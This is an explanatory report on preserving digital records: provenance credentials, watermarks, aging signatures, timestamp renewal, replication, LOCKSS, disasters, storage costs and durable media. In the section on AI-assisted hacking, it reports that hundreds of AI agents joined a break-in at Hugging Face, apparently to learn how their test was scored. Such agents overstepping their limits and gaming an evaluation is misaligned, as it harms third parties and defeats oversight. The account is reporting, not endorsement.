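Credentials are also easy to lose because they are metadata, information stored alongside the picture. A screenshot doesn't copy the metadata, and much of the software that websites use to shrink images removes it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its credential intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real footage, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

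Companies that make cameras, phones and AI models have adopted credentials much more widely than the platforms that display images. Leica sold the first camera with credentials in 2023, and Sony and Nikon followed. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs every photograph taken with its camera app, and OpenAI, Google and Adobe attach credentials to the images their models generate. A California law passed in 2025 is due to require large platforms to show users this information from January 2027 and to prohibit them from knowingly removing it.

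A missing credential is not evidence that a photograph is fake, since nearly all genuine photographs lack one. An archive that wants credentials should get the original files from the photographer instead of copying them from social media. Converting a file to a new format breaks the signature and changes the hash, which is another reason to keep the originals.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image in ways that people can't see but a detector can. For text, a common method uses the preceding words to pick out a secret half of the vocabulary, and the model then slightly favors words from that half. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 will come from the secret half, give or take 7. If 140 do, the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in ten million.

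A watermark is much stronger evidence that a model produced a text than the result of a general detector of machine text, but it works only if the model's developer took part. Anyone running a model on their own computer can switch the watermark off, and heavy paraphrasing weakens it. A watermark can also make people doubt something real. If someone uses an AI editor to retouch one corner of a genuine photograph, the editor may mark the whole image, and others can then use the mark to discredit the photograph.

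C2PA handles stripped metadata by putting an identifier in a watermark, which a reader can use to look up the lost credential in a database. Over decades, this only helps if somebody preserves the database too.

### How signatures expire as evidence

Credentials and timestamps both depend on signatures, which become weaker evidence with age. One reason is that keys leak. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. A thief with a stolen key can backdate a forgery by setting the clock back before signing it. Even an authority that closes in an orderly way stops publishing the lists of revoked certificates that readers need to check its old signatures.

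The mathematics can also fail, as it has begun to for short RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key and sign whatever they like, with any date. Researchers test how hard this is by factoring public challenge numbers. They use the results to recommend key lengths, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. In 2020 the record for the largest challenge number factored was 829 bits, and good practice by then was to use keys of at least 2,048 bits.

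That record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number on September 3, as Cook reported in *New RSA number factored*. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher then factored an 896-bit number using the company's AI, Claude, and idle graphics processors (GPUs). In *RSA-896*, the researcher, Weis (2026), published both 135-digit primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

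*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs. Using the standard formula for the running time of the best public method, the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder to factor. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key would be only about 30 times harder, requiring some 900 GPU-years, or a month on 10,000 GPUs, which many companies and governments have. An attack may already be cheaper than that, since *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that AI agents working with cryptographers had cut the cost of forging signatures with such keys.

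Keys of 1,024 bits were normal until about 2010, so signatures on the earliest digital records are most at risk. Someone has factored the keys of a certificate authority from the 1990s, according to a news roundup by the software company Cosmic (2026). A signature that appears to come from that authority in 1997 is no longer evidence that a record is genuine or dates from that year, unless something else shows that the signature existed before the keys were factored.

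Newer methods may also be vulnerable. On December 2, NSA (2026), the US agency for signals intelligence and code security, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It told operators of national security systems to list every digital signature they depend on and to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, but did not name the affected methods.

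Outside experts disagree about which methods those are. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a popular alternative to RSA with much shorter keys, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the algorithms the advisory still allows are the ones the NSA had already specified in earlier guidance. Hurst's point is fair, but archivists should plan for Valsorda being right. C2PA permits signatures that use two of these 256-bit curves, so a large share of today's content credentials could become forgeable.

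Tsai (2026) notes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that British officials saw "no immediate threat". That is more reassuring for a bank than for an archive, because a bank can replace its keys next year and be safe from then on, but nobody can go back to 2015 to re-sign a document from that year.

### Renewing a timestamp

An archive can protect an old timestamp by timestamping it again with a stronger method while the old one is still sound. Suppose an authority signed an archive's root in 2008 with a 1,024-bit RSA key. In 2014, when nobody could break such keys, the archive bundled the root with the 2008 timestamp, hashed the bundle, and had an authority sign the hash with a 2,048-bit key. In 2027 it does this again, adding the 2014 timestamp to the bundle and using a post-quantum signature.

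A reader in 2060 works backwards. The 2027 signature can still be trusted, so the 2014 timestamp existed by 2027. Nobody could have forged it by then, so it is genuine. The 2014 timestamp in turn shows that the 2008 timestamp existed by 2014, when nobody could have forged that one either. The root and every file under it therefore date from 2008 or earlier.

If the archive had missed the 2014 renewal, it could not have repaired the chain later. A new timestamp in 2027 would prove only that the 2008 timestamp existed by 2027, and by then anyone with enough GPUs could have forged it. At each renewal, the archive also has to save the certificates and revocation lists valid at the time, because the authority may no longer exist when a reader needs them.

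Renewing a signature takes little work because the archive sends off one new hash for the whole collection. Replacing a weak hash function takes more, because the archive has to read every file again and build a new tree with a better function. For 10 petabytes at a gigabyte a second, that takes nearly four months, so the archive can't wait until the old function has failed. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A dishonest donor able to do this could deposit one file and later present the other in its place. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard format for both kinds of renewal, the Evidence Record Syntax, in 2007.

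The weakness of this approach is that people may not know when a method fails. The reader's argument holds only if nobody could forge the old signature at the time of renewal, and anyone who learns to forge it has good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so a judge in 2060 may not know the month from which to distrust the affected signatures. An archive would be unwise to wait for NIST's RSA deadlines, which *Is RSA broken?* lists as 2030 for discouraging its use and 2035 for banning it.

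Using unrelated methods together gives some protection in case one fails. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assesses a new attack on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The panel found the attack far too slow to threaten those standards at present, but expected improvements. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which any scheme can be replaced quickly.

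An archive could follow that advice by having one authority sign its root with ML-DSA, NIST's lattice standard, and another with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions. SLH-DSA signatures are large, at 8 to 50 kilobytes, but the archive needs only one for the whole tree. A root printed in a newspaper needs no signature, and neither do the dates in Bitcoin's ledger, which depend on hashes and an enormous amount of accumulated computing. Someone who broke Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures could steal coins but couldn't easily rewrite a block from 2017.

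### Custody, context and physical originals

Archivists were judging whether documents were genuine long before computers. They check the chain of custody, meaning who has held a document at each moment since its creation. They also check whether the document fits its context, such as the letters filed around it and the replies kept elsewhere. When there is a physical original, they can test the paper and ink.

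In the 2000s, investigators found 29 forged documents that someone had slipped into 12 genuine files at the UK's National Archives. Some supported a claim that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, in 1945. The documents' custody gave no reason for suspicion, because they were in a national archive with proper reference numbers. Physical evidence exposed the forgeries, because someone had printed the wartime letterheads on a laser printer. Timestamped scans of the files from before the intrusion would have revealed the added documents immediately, even if the forger had used an old typewriter and old paper.

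| A later reader's doubt | Stronger evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed this digital file since 2026? | Hash and timestamp | They reveal a change of one letter, and the reader needn't trust the archive |
| Did someone add this page to an old file? | Dated scans, if they exist; otherwise paper and ink | A forger can't put a new page into an old scan without changing its hash |
| Is this photograph really from 1944? | The original print or negative, and its custody | A timestamp reaches back only to the day someone obtained it |
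| Did a person write this? | Drafts, contracts and witnesses | The hash is the same whoever wrote it |
| Is what it says true? | Independent records that agree | A false statement can have a perfect timestamp |

The Auschwitz Memorial's best answer to the invented portraits is its collection of nearly 39,000 registration photographs. In January 1945 the SS ordered two prisoners in the camp's photographic laboratory, Wilhelm Brasse and Bronisław Jureczek, to burn its pictures, but they saved these. Many show a prisoner number that a historian can look for in transport lists and death records, some of which are in other countries. To fake one convincingly, a forger would need old photographic paper, access to the collection, and matching entries in archives that the forger does not control.

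An expert may need days to gather this kind of evidence for a single document, while a computer can check a million hashes in hours. Most records made today also have no physical original. Context is becoming easier to fake too, because a language model can write a politician's entire correspondence, with replies, in a consistent style. But the model can't place those replies in other institutions' collections before the date those institutions published their roots. If many archives timestamp everything they acquire, the context of 2026 will already be fixed when a forger tries to fake it in 2040.

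A custody log should therefore go into the tree with the files. At each handover, the old and new keepers can both sign an entry with the date, the file's hash and the reason for the transfer. Each entry takes a few minutes, and later readers can see who had the file and whether it changed while they had it. The log would matter most if a keeper were a government that wanted the record changed.

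## Keeping digital copies intact year after year

A timestamp can prove a file's date only if the file survives undamaged. Data centers usually replace hard disks after roughly five years, so a file that lasts a century will move to new disks about twenty times.

### How stored data goes bad

Disks can't always read back the data stored on them. Manufacturers typically specify no more than one such error per 10¹⁵ bits, according to *Archival Storage* (2025), a talk by David Rosenthal, who co-founded the LOCKSS preservation program at Stanford University. Reading a petabyte (a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) from disks that meet this specification could therefore produce up to eight errors. The specification for new LTO-9 tape is 100,000 times stricter, though tape degrades with wear.

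Silent corruption is harder to deal with, because the system returns wrong data without reporting an error. *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2010) describes a test in which CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes to its storage systems over six months. The test found 192 megabytes of silent corruption, about two-thirds of which was still wrong on a second reading. At that rate, a petabyte would lose more than a megabyte in half a year. That loss could ruin one photograph or put a wrong letter in each of a million documents.

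Operator error may cause more data loss than disk failure. Staff at the San Diego Supercomputer Center told Rosenthal that it had caused three-quarters of the center's data losses over 20 years. Moving data is also risky. When the Library of Congress moved its preservation copies to Amazon's cloud, about one hash in a million did not match.

### Five copies for a billion years

The standard way to keep data intact is to store several copies, compare them regularly, and overwrite any bad copy with a good one. This can work extremely well against random errors. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) discusses the method because an institution that wanted to fix its values for a very long time would need to store them without error. In response to a reader's question, lead author Lukas Finnveden estimated how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte for a billion years.

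Finnveden assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day. This rate comes from computer memory, which is probably less stable than a disk. At that rate, each bit in a single copy of the petabyte would flip about 5.5 times on average over a billion years (3.65 × 10¹¹ days). Each bit would have a 0.4% chance of never flipping, so the copy would become noise.

Now suppose the archive stores each bit N times and resets all N copies to the majority value once a day. With three copies, the archive loses a bit only if two copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is

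3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²².

Multiplied by the number of days and the number of bits, that gives about two million errors, which Finnveden rounds to a million. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and there are ten ways to choose three from five. The daily chance falls to

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³².

The expected number of errors in the whole petabyte is then 0.0001, so there is a 99.99% chance that every bit is right.

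| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in a petabyte after a century | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 billion | Nothing readable left |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 million |
| 5 | 0.00000000001 | 0.0001 |

Voting can't help if an earthquake destroys the building, so Finnveden places five copies at each of five sites, for a total of 25. Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any given day, or about once every three years, and staff rebuild it from the others within a day. The chance of losing all five sites on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵, so there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site survives at every moment of the billion years.

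An archive can save space by splitting a file into ten pieces and computing four extra ones, instead of storing whole copies. Any ten of the fourteen pieces are enough to rebuild the file, so if each is kept on a different disk, the file survives the loss of any four disks. This takes 40% more storage than the file alone, compared with 400% more for whole copies that give the same protection.

The estimate assumes that bits flip independently, the voting is error-free, and staff notice a lost site at once. It also assumes that a functioning civilization supplies electricity and new hardware the whole time, so it does not apply to a collapse.

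### When copies fail together

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in an ordinary archive. Suppose an archive has three copies, each with a 1% chance of loss in a year, and makes no repairs until the year ends. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now add a 0.1% chance of something that destroys every copy at once, such as a stolen administrator's password. If s is the chance of that shared cause, q the chance of losing each copy separately, and n the number of copies, the chance of total loss is

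s + (1 − s) × qⁿ.

With these numbers, the annual risk of losing every copy is just over one in a thousand, about a thousand times higher than before. The risk over a full century goes from 0.01% to almost 10%. Seven more copies of the same kind would barely reduce it, because the shared cause would destroy those too. Archivists and engineers call losses from a shared cause correlated failure.

Rosenthal's main doubt about reliability estimates also concerns independence. His 2010 paper sets a modest-sounding target, a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte for a century without a single wrong bit. If bits decay at random, like radioactive atoms, each would need a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. Testing this within a year would require watching a thousand petabyte-sized systems, and if they just met the target, only a handful would show any flipped bits.

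Testing the long-term reliability of storage systems directly is too expensive for anyone, so the figures that manufacturers quote come from models. Sun Microsystems advertised a storage system with a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years, while its sales terms disclaimed all liability for lost data. Rosenthal points out that such models usually assume independent errors and bug-free software, assumptions that every study of real systems has contradicted.

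Finnveden's flip rate is pessimistic, at about 18 times the rate of lasting corruption that CERN measured. But real errors come in clusters, and the estimate leaves out bugs, careless staff and intruders, so the 99.99% is best read as an upper limit. The estimate is good evidence that archives can correct random flips with few resources, and that they should put most of their effort into guarding against causes that can damage many copies at once.

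### How LOCKSS libraries compare copies

Rosenthal and the librarian Vicky Reich started LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") in 1998 so that libraries could keep their own copies of online journals, as hundreds of them had always done with printed ones. They argue in their *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025) that, on a limited budget, data survives better in many cheap, unreliable copies than in one expensive, durable one. For example, if three independent copies each have a 5% risk of being lost in a given year, the risk of losing all three that year is 0.0125%, an eighth of the risk for a single copy with a 0.1% chance of loss.

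Each library in the network runs a computer that holds its own copies. Suppose one of them is due to check a year's issues of a chemistry journal. According to CLOCKSS, the dark archive for journals, which runs on this software, the check has four steps:

1. The computer picks a random sample of the other libraries' computers and sends each of them a new random number.
2. Each of those computers adds a random number of its own, joins both numbers to every file in its copy, and returns the resulting hashes.
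3. The first computer does the same calculation on its own files and compares the results.
4. If the others agree with one another but not with it, it fetches a new copy from one of them, confirms that this copy matches, and replaces the bad one.

The random numbers make every answer different, so a computer that has lost a file can't send a hash it stored years ago. Around 2014, each CLOCKSS computer checked each set of files roughly every 100 days. With 12 computers, one of the copies was checked about every eight days.

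*Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a network in which a computer repairs its copy only when a large majority of voters, such as four-fifths, disagree with it. A closer vote raises an alarm for a person to investigate, because random damage would rarely spoil many copies in the same way. The network also works slowly on purpose, to give people time to notice an attack. In simulations, an attacker who instantly took over a third of the computers and then kept attacking for decades raised a reader's chance of seeing a damaged copy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

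Those simulations assumed that libraries would run several independently written versions of the software. But libraries had few programmers to spare, and Stanford ended up writing nearly all of it. Reich and Rosenthal now describe the result as a "monoculture", in which one serious flaw could affect every copy.

Still, the network has worked when publishers have failed. The chemistry journal *Heterocycles* stopped publishing in 2023 after 50 years and disappeared from its publisher's website, so even subscribers lost access. CLOCKSS had the whole run, and in June 2024 the University of Edinburgh and Stanford made all 106 volumes free to read online.

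### Fires, thieves and a deleted account

Recent disasters had very different causes, but the outcome depended mostly on whether a separate copy existed and whether anyone could use it.

The worst loss was in South Korea, where a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025, while workers were moving equipment. The fire shut down hundreds of public services and destroyed G-Drive, where about 125,000 civil servants stored their work. The government lost 858 terabytes. G-Drive had no outside backup, which officials blamed on its large capacity, though some formal documents survived in another system. At the March 2025 list price of Amazon's cheapest archive service, storing a second copy would have cost less than $10,000 a year, though a government might reasonably object to keeping its files on a foreign company's servers.

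After a cyberattack in October 2023, the British Library still had safe copies of its digital collections but no working systems on which to restore them, according to its own March 2024 review. A criminal gang called Rhysida had copied about 600 gigabytes of the library's files, including personal data about staff and readers, and encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. The gang probably got in through a remote-access server that lacked multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. The library refused to pay a ransom, and the gang published the files.

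In October 2024, intruders stole account details for 31 million Internet Archive users while someone else flooded the site with traffic. News reports blamed an access token, a kind of password for software, that staff had left exposed. The collections appear to have survived, but the site was offline for days, and some services took weeks to return.

Using a large cloud company removes some risks and adds others. *A Risk Driven Approach to Bitstream Preservation* (Wheatley 2022, updated 2025) describes how the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost its entire Google Cloud subscription in 2024. Google deleted both copies of the fund's data at once, and the fund recovered most of it only because it had a third copy with another company. War can also destroy several copies at once. *Cyber Security and Resilience for Digital Preservation Part 1* (Lowrie and Stewart 2026) warns that armed forces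 now target cloud data centers, and cites Iranian strikes from early 2026.

### What AI-assisted hacking changes

AI makes it more likely that attackers will reach every copy at once. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was so good at hacking. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was unsure how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws.

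AI agents shorten the time between the announcement of a security flaw and the first attacks that use it. They also make small archives more worthwhile to attack. A county archive with a ten-year-old server may have been safe partly because no skilled hacker would spend a week on it, but running an AI agent for a week costs little.

AI agents may also damage systems that nobody asked them to attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their own test was scored. Agents could damage an archive in the same way if it held something useful to them.

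Neither piece of evidence concerns libraries directly, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But if AI raised the yearly chance of a shared attack in the earlier example from 0.1% to 1%, three online copies would be only about twice as safe as one.

### Making copies fail separately

The cheapest improvement is often to move an existing copy rather than buy another. If the shared cause, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, can destroy only two of the three copies, the yearly chance of losing all three falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 90,000. Which copy to move, and where, depends on the cause.

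Archives should keep one copy offline, such as on shelved tapes that no computer can reach, to protect against ransomware and mistaken deletions. Copies that synchronize automatically give little protection because they also copy the damage. An offline copy is harder to check, so staff should read it on a schedule. Even media that could be left alone for centuries would not be enough with only one copy, which could still burn or be stolen.

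Keeping copies on different software protects against a flaw that would affect every copy on the same system. This costs more, because staff have to learn and maintain two systems. The UK's National Archives keeps two copies in the cloud through a contractor and a third on its own premises, arranged so that people can understand it without the contractor's software.

No single person should be able to delete every copy. Reich calls insider attack the biggest threat to digital preservation, so separate institutions should hold copies under separate passwords. Keeping copies in separate countries helps protect them from war, local disasters and changes in the law. CLOCKSS stores identical copies at eleven libraries in Scotland, Australia, Japan, Germany, Canada and the United States. Spreading private records this widely makes leaks more likely. Encryption can protect them, but the records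 become unreadable if the key is lost.

An archive also needs to practice restoring its data. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the live database by mistake, and the company then discovered that its regular backups had not been working. Practice also shows how long recovery takes. Copying back a petabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes at least three months.

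Checking a random sample of files between full rehearsals takes few resources, but it reliably finds only widespread damage. If one file in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad file. If only one in a million is bad, the same sample will probably miss it. Wheatley reports that the University of Illinois first checked everything it had in the cloud and now checks new files and a random sample of old ones.

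### A checklist

The NDSA, an American alliance, publishes preservation levels that an archive can use to assess itself. Three of the five areas in the 2019 version concern the safety of stored copies, and the other two cover descriptions and file formats.

| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Two complete copies in separate places | Three copies, at least one in a different region | One copy facing different disasters, and one on a different type of media | Three copies that each face different disasters, with as few shared weaknesses as possible |
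| Integrity | Record a hash for every file and scan for viruses | Check hashes whenever files move, and store a backup of the hashes elsewhere | Check hashes at fixed intervals and record the results | Also check after unusual events, and repair damaged files |
| Control | Decide who may read, change, move or delete files | Write those permissions down and enforce them | Log who did what | Review the logs regularly |

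An archive with little money should reach level 2 in every row before trying for level 4 in any. The levels do not explicitly require an offline copy or a practice restoration, so an archive should add both.

The Digital Preservation Coalition's newest guidance, *Cyber Security and Resilience for Digital Preservation Part 3* (Lowrie and Stewart, 2026), fills part of that gap with a three-stage plan. In the first six months, an archive gives a senior person responsibility for security, counts its independent copies, turns on multi-factor authentication, and arranges "offline or geographically distributed backups". Over the next year, it separates its riskiest systems from the rest, reviews its suppliers, and runs practice emergencies. After 18 months, it makes larger changes to storage.

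An archive needs both distance between its copies and an offline copy, although that advice treats either one as enough. Backups in three cities are still vulnerable to one stolen password if all three are online. AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks, so the archive should make the offline copy in the first month.

### What a petabyte costs to keep

Storage is now fairly cheap. Rosenthal's 2025 talk gives list prices from that March for the cheapest archive services. Amazon charged about $10,900 a year to store a petabyte, Google $13,200 and Microsoft $22,000. Retrieving the data costs much more, at $49,550 for Amazon, $210,810 for Google and $40,100 for Microsoft. Reading the entire Amazon copy once a year to check it would cost over four times as much as storing it.

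A plausible yearly budget for three separate copies of one petabyte looks like this, with the staffing figure as an assumption:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Copy with Amazon | $10,900 |
| Copy with Microsoft | $22,000 |
| Offline copy: a $20,000 tape machine and 56 tapes at $100 each, spread over seven years | $3,700 |
| Test restoration of 5% of each cloud copy | $4,500 |
| Half the time of an engineer who costs $120,000 a year | $60,000 |
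| **Total** | **about $101,000** |

These prices are probably too low for late 2026. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025) cites reports that demand from AI companies has caused shortages and price rises for disks and solid-state drives. Rosenthal also warns that his figures leave out the many small fees that cloud services charge, so anyone planning a budget should get new quotes.

A one-time gift can pay for storage indefinitely if prices keep falling. If the first year costs c and the cost falls by a fraction d each year, the total is c ÷ d, ignoring interest. Rosenthal's 2010 paper used a British Library estimate that costs fall 30% a year, which makes the total 3.3 times the first year's cost. If costs fall 5% a year, the total is 20 times the first year's cost. Salaries do not fall, so paying an engineer $60,000 a year forever would take a $2 million endowment that earns 3% a year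 after inflation.

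## Storing records where nobody will tend them

An endowment protects an archive only while there are staff to pay. A university may close its library in a bad year and leave the disks in a shed. If the power fails for years, nobody can run the machines. Flash drives also slowly lose their data, because their cells leak electrons and need regular rewriting, as Rosenthal explains in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026). A new government may take over a national archive and order its staff to delete files, and within an afternoon they can delete any copy they control. Another copy stored elsewhere helps in all of these cases if it needs no electricity, money or staff and nobody can edit it.

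Many archivists distrust untended storage. Tadic (2026) argues in *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* that preservation can't be "store and ignore", because someone has to check the files and convert those in obsolete formats. That is a good reason not to leave an archive's working copies untended. An untended copy is insurance in case this work stops, so it should be an extra copy, in the simplest formats available.

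### The media compared

Microfilm carries shrunken photographs of pages. PiqlFilm, from the Norwegian company Piql, is similar but mostly stores data, in patterns like tiny QR codes. An M-Disc is a recordable DVD or Blu-ray disc with a mineral-like recording layer instead of the usual dye. The best-known example of etched nickel is the Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk, which is about three inches across and holds pages describing more than 1,500 languages. Costs and speeds in the table are approximate.

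| Medium | Capacity | Claimed life | Basis for the claim | Cost | Writing speed | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid-free paper | 3 KB of text a page | Centuries | Aging tests and surviving old books | Cents a page | A page a second | Eyes |
| Silver microfilm on polyester | 2,500 pages a reel | 500 years | Aging tests and decades of use | Cents a page | A page or two a second | Strong lens and light |
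| PiqlFilm | 120 GB a reel | 500 to 2,000 years | Aging tests by the maker | By quotation | 21 TB in several months | Scanner and decoding software |
| M-Disc | 100 GB a disc | 1,000 years | Aging tests that disagree | $20 a disc | 18 MB a second | Blu-ray drive |
| Etched nickel | 13,000 pages a disk | 2,000 to 10,000 years | Mostly nickel's resistance to corrosion | High for the master, less for copies | Slow for the master | Microscope |
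| Ceramic tiles | Up to 5 million characters a tile | Up to a million years | Ancient pottery | Made to order | Slow | Eyes or a lens |
| Laser-written glass | 2 or 4.8 TB a plate | Over 10,000 years | Heating to 440–500 °C | Not on sale | 2 to 8 MB a second | Automated microscope and trained software |
| Synthetic DNA | 43 million TB a gram, in tests on tiny files | Thousands of years | Aging tests and ancient DNA | $8 to $14 a kilobyte | Days a batch | Sequencing laboratory |

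Paper and ceramics have the best evidence of durability, since people can examine examples that are centuries or millennia old. But these are only the examples that survived, and we can learn little from them about how many others perished. Claims about how long newer media last depend almost entirely on laboratory tests lasting weeks or months, and those tests can conflict. A US Navy laboratory found in 2009 that M-Disc DVDs stayed readable after a day in hot, humid conditions that ruined other brands. France's national testing laboratory later ran a longer test in slightly hotter conditions, and the M-Discs lasted no longer than ordinary DVDs.

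### Where a claim of 1,000 years comes from

Most materials decay faster when they are hot. Testers therefore heat samples to several temperatures, time how long each takes to fail, and calculate how long one would last in a cool room. They use an equation named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius:

k = A × e^(−E/RT).

Here k is the speed of the decay, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. E is the activation energy, which is how much energy the reaction needs to get started, and A is a constant for the material. If a sample fails once a fixed amount of decay has happened, its lifetime is proportional to 1/k. The lifetimes at a cool temperature and a hot one are then related by

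t(cool) ÷ t(hot) = e^[(E/R) × (1/T(cool) − 1/T(hot))].

Suppose samples of a new film fail after 30 days at 90 °C and after 120 days at 75 °C. Those two results give an activation energy of about 97 kilojoules per mole. With that value, the equation gives a life of about 180 years at 20 °C and 3,300 years at 0 °C. The maker could truthfully advertise either figure, so a claimed lifetime means little without a storage temperature.

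The calculation also magnifies small errors. If the samples at 75 °C had failed after 100 days instead of 120, the predicted life at 0 °C would be 820 years instead of 3,300. Testing at more temperatures, with many samples at each, reduces this problem but can't remove it.

A worse problem is that the film may also decay in a second way that the test doesn't detect. A reaction that would take ten years to ruin the film at 75 °C would hardly show in a 120-day test. If its activation energy were only 50 kilojoules per mole, cooling would slow it much less than the measured reaction. At 0 °C it would ruin the film in about 1,150 years, long before the measured reaction would. The test can also underestimate the film's life, because heat can soften a plastic layer that would never soften in a cold vault.

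Libraries did not foresee how some of their storage materials would decay. For decades they used microfilm made of cellulose acetate, which was safer than earlier, flammable film. As acetate breaks down, it gives off acetic acid, which speeds up further breakdown, and a closed can traps the acid. In many collections, the film now smells of vinegar and is shrinking.

Heating a sample does not test the risk of breakage, flooding or theft. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment assessed these risks for piqlFilm. In *A risk assessment of the Piql Preservation Services*, Agerup, Nystuen and colleagues (2016) rated fire, chemicals, and theft or sabotage by insiders as severe risks. They found that the film's main weakness was the emulsion, the thin layer that carries the data, and wanted more tests of how water, smoke and the weight of anything stacked on top affect the film.

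Meanwhile, the advertised lifespan of Piql's film has grown. Plastics The Mag's *Humanity's data stored in a Norwegian bunker* puts it at 500 years or more. New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive* reports up to 1,000, based on Piql's own simulated aging tests, and Arctic World Archive's *What "forever" really means in data storage?* now gives over 2,000 under ideal conditions. Better tests could justify a higher figure, but no reel has yet lasted even 25 years.

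### Glass

Microsoft's Project Silica has the strongest recent results for a dense medium. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* summarizes the results, which the team published in Nature in February 2026. A laser fires extremely short pulses into a glass plate 12 centimeters square and 2 millimeters thick. Each pulse changes a tiny spot, called a voxel, without cracking the surrounding glass. A microscope photographs the voxels layer by layer, and a machine-learning model turns the blurry images back into bits.

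The team used two kinds of voxel. In pure fused silica, the laser makes tiny elongated holes that can each point in one of eight directions, so each hole stores three bits. About 15% of those bits are used for error correction, so writing 10 million voxels a second records 25.6 megabits of data a second. A plate has 301 layers and holds 4.84 terabytes, which one beam would take 17 days to write.

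The other kind works in borosilicate, the cheaper glass used in oven doors. Each spot stores two bits before error correction, written by a single pulse at one of four strengths that changes how fast light travels through the glass there. A plate holds less, 2.02 terabytes in 258 layers, but reading it takes one camera instead of three or four. Four beams together wrote 65.9 megabits (8 megabytes) a second, which could fill a plate in under three days. In 2021, a University of Southampton team using a related method wrote 230 kilobytes a second, according to Optica.

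For the aging test, the team heated written borosilicate to between 440 and 500 °C and measured how the marks faded by shining light through them. The Arrhenius equation then gave a life of more than 10,000 years at 290 °C, and longer at room temperature. This is a more cautious extrapolation than most, because 290 °C is far hotter than any archive. But the test covered only the fading of the marks. Richard Black, who led the project, accepts in Dumé's *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years* (2026) that it leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. The same article promises 4.8 terabytes for 10,000 years, which combines the capacity of one glass with the aging test on the other. (Earlier tests on fused silica had also suggested a very long life.)

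Nobody can buy a machine that writes data into glass. Microsoft finished the research in 2025, and Black's *Project Silica* (2026) describes the path to a product as "gated only by the laser", which is still too expensive. Rosenthal's *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, praises the work but predicts that it will fail in the market. Lasers would get cheaper if many people bought them, but the archival market is too small for that. Two IBM analysts whose talk Rosenthal attended likewise see no viable alternative to tape, hard disks and flash within ten years.

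Interest rates also make glass less attractive to companies. At 3% a year, avoiding a $100 expense in 50 years is worth only $23 today, so a company would rather buy cheap tape now and replace it later. That makes sense if the company expects to exist in 50 years, but a copy meant to outlast its owner can't rely on anyone to replace the tape. A foundation could therefore reasonably pay for glass that no cloud provider wants.

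### DNA

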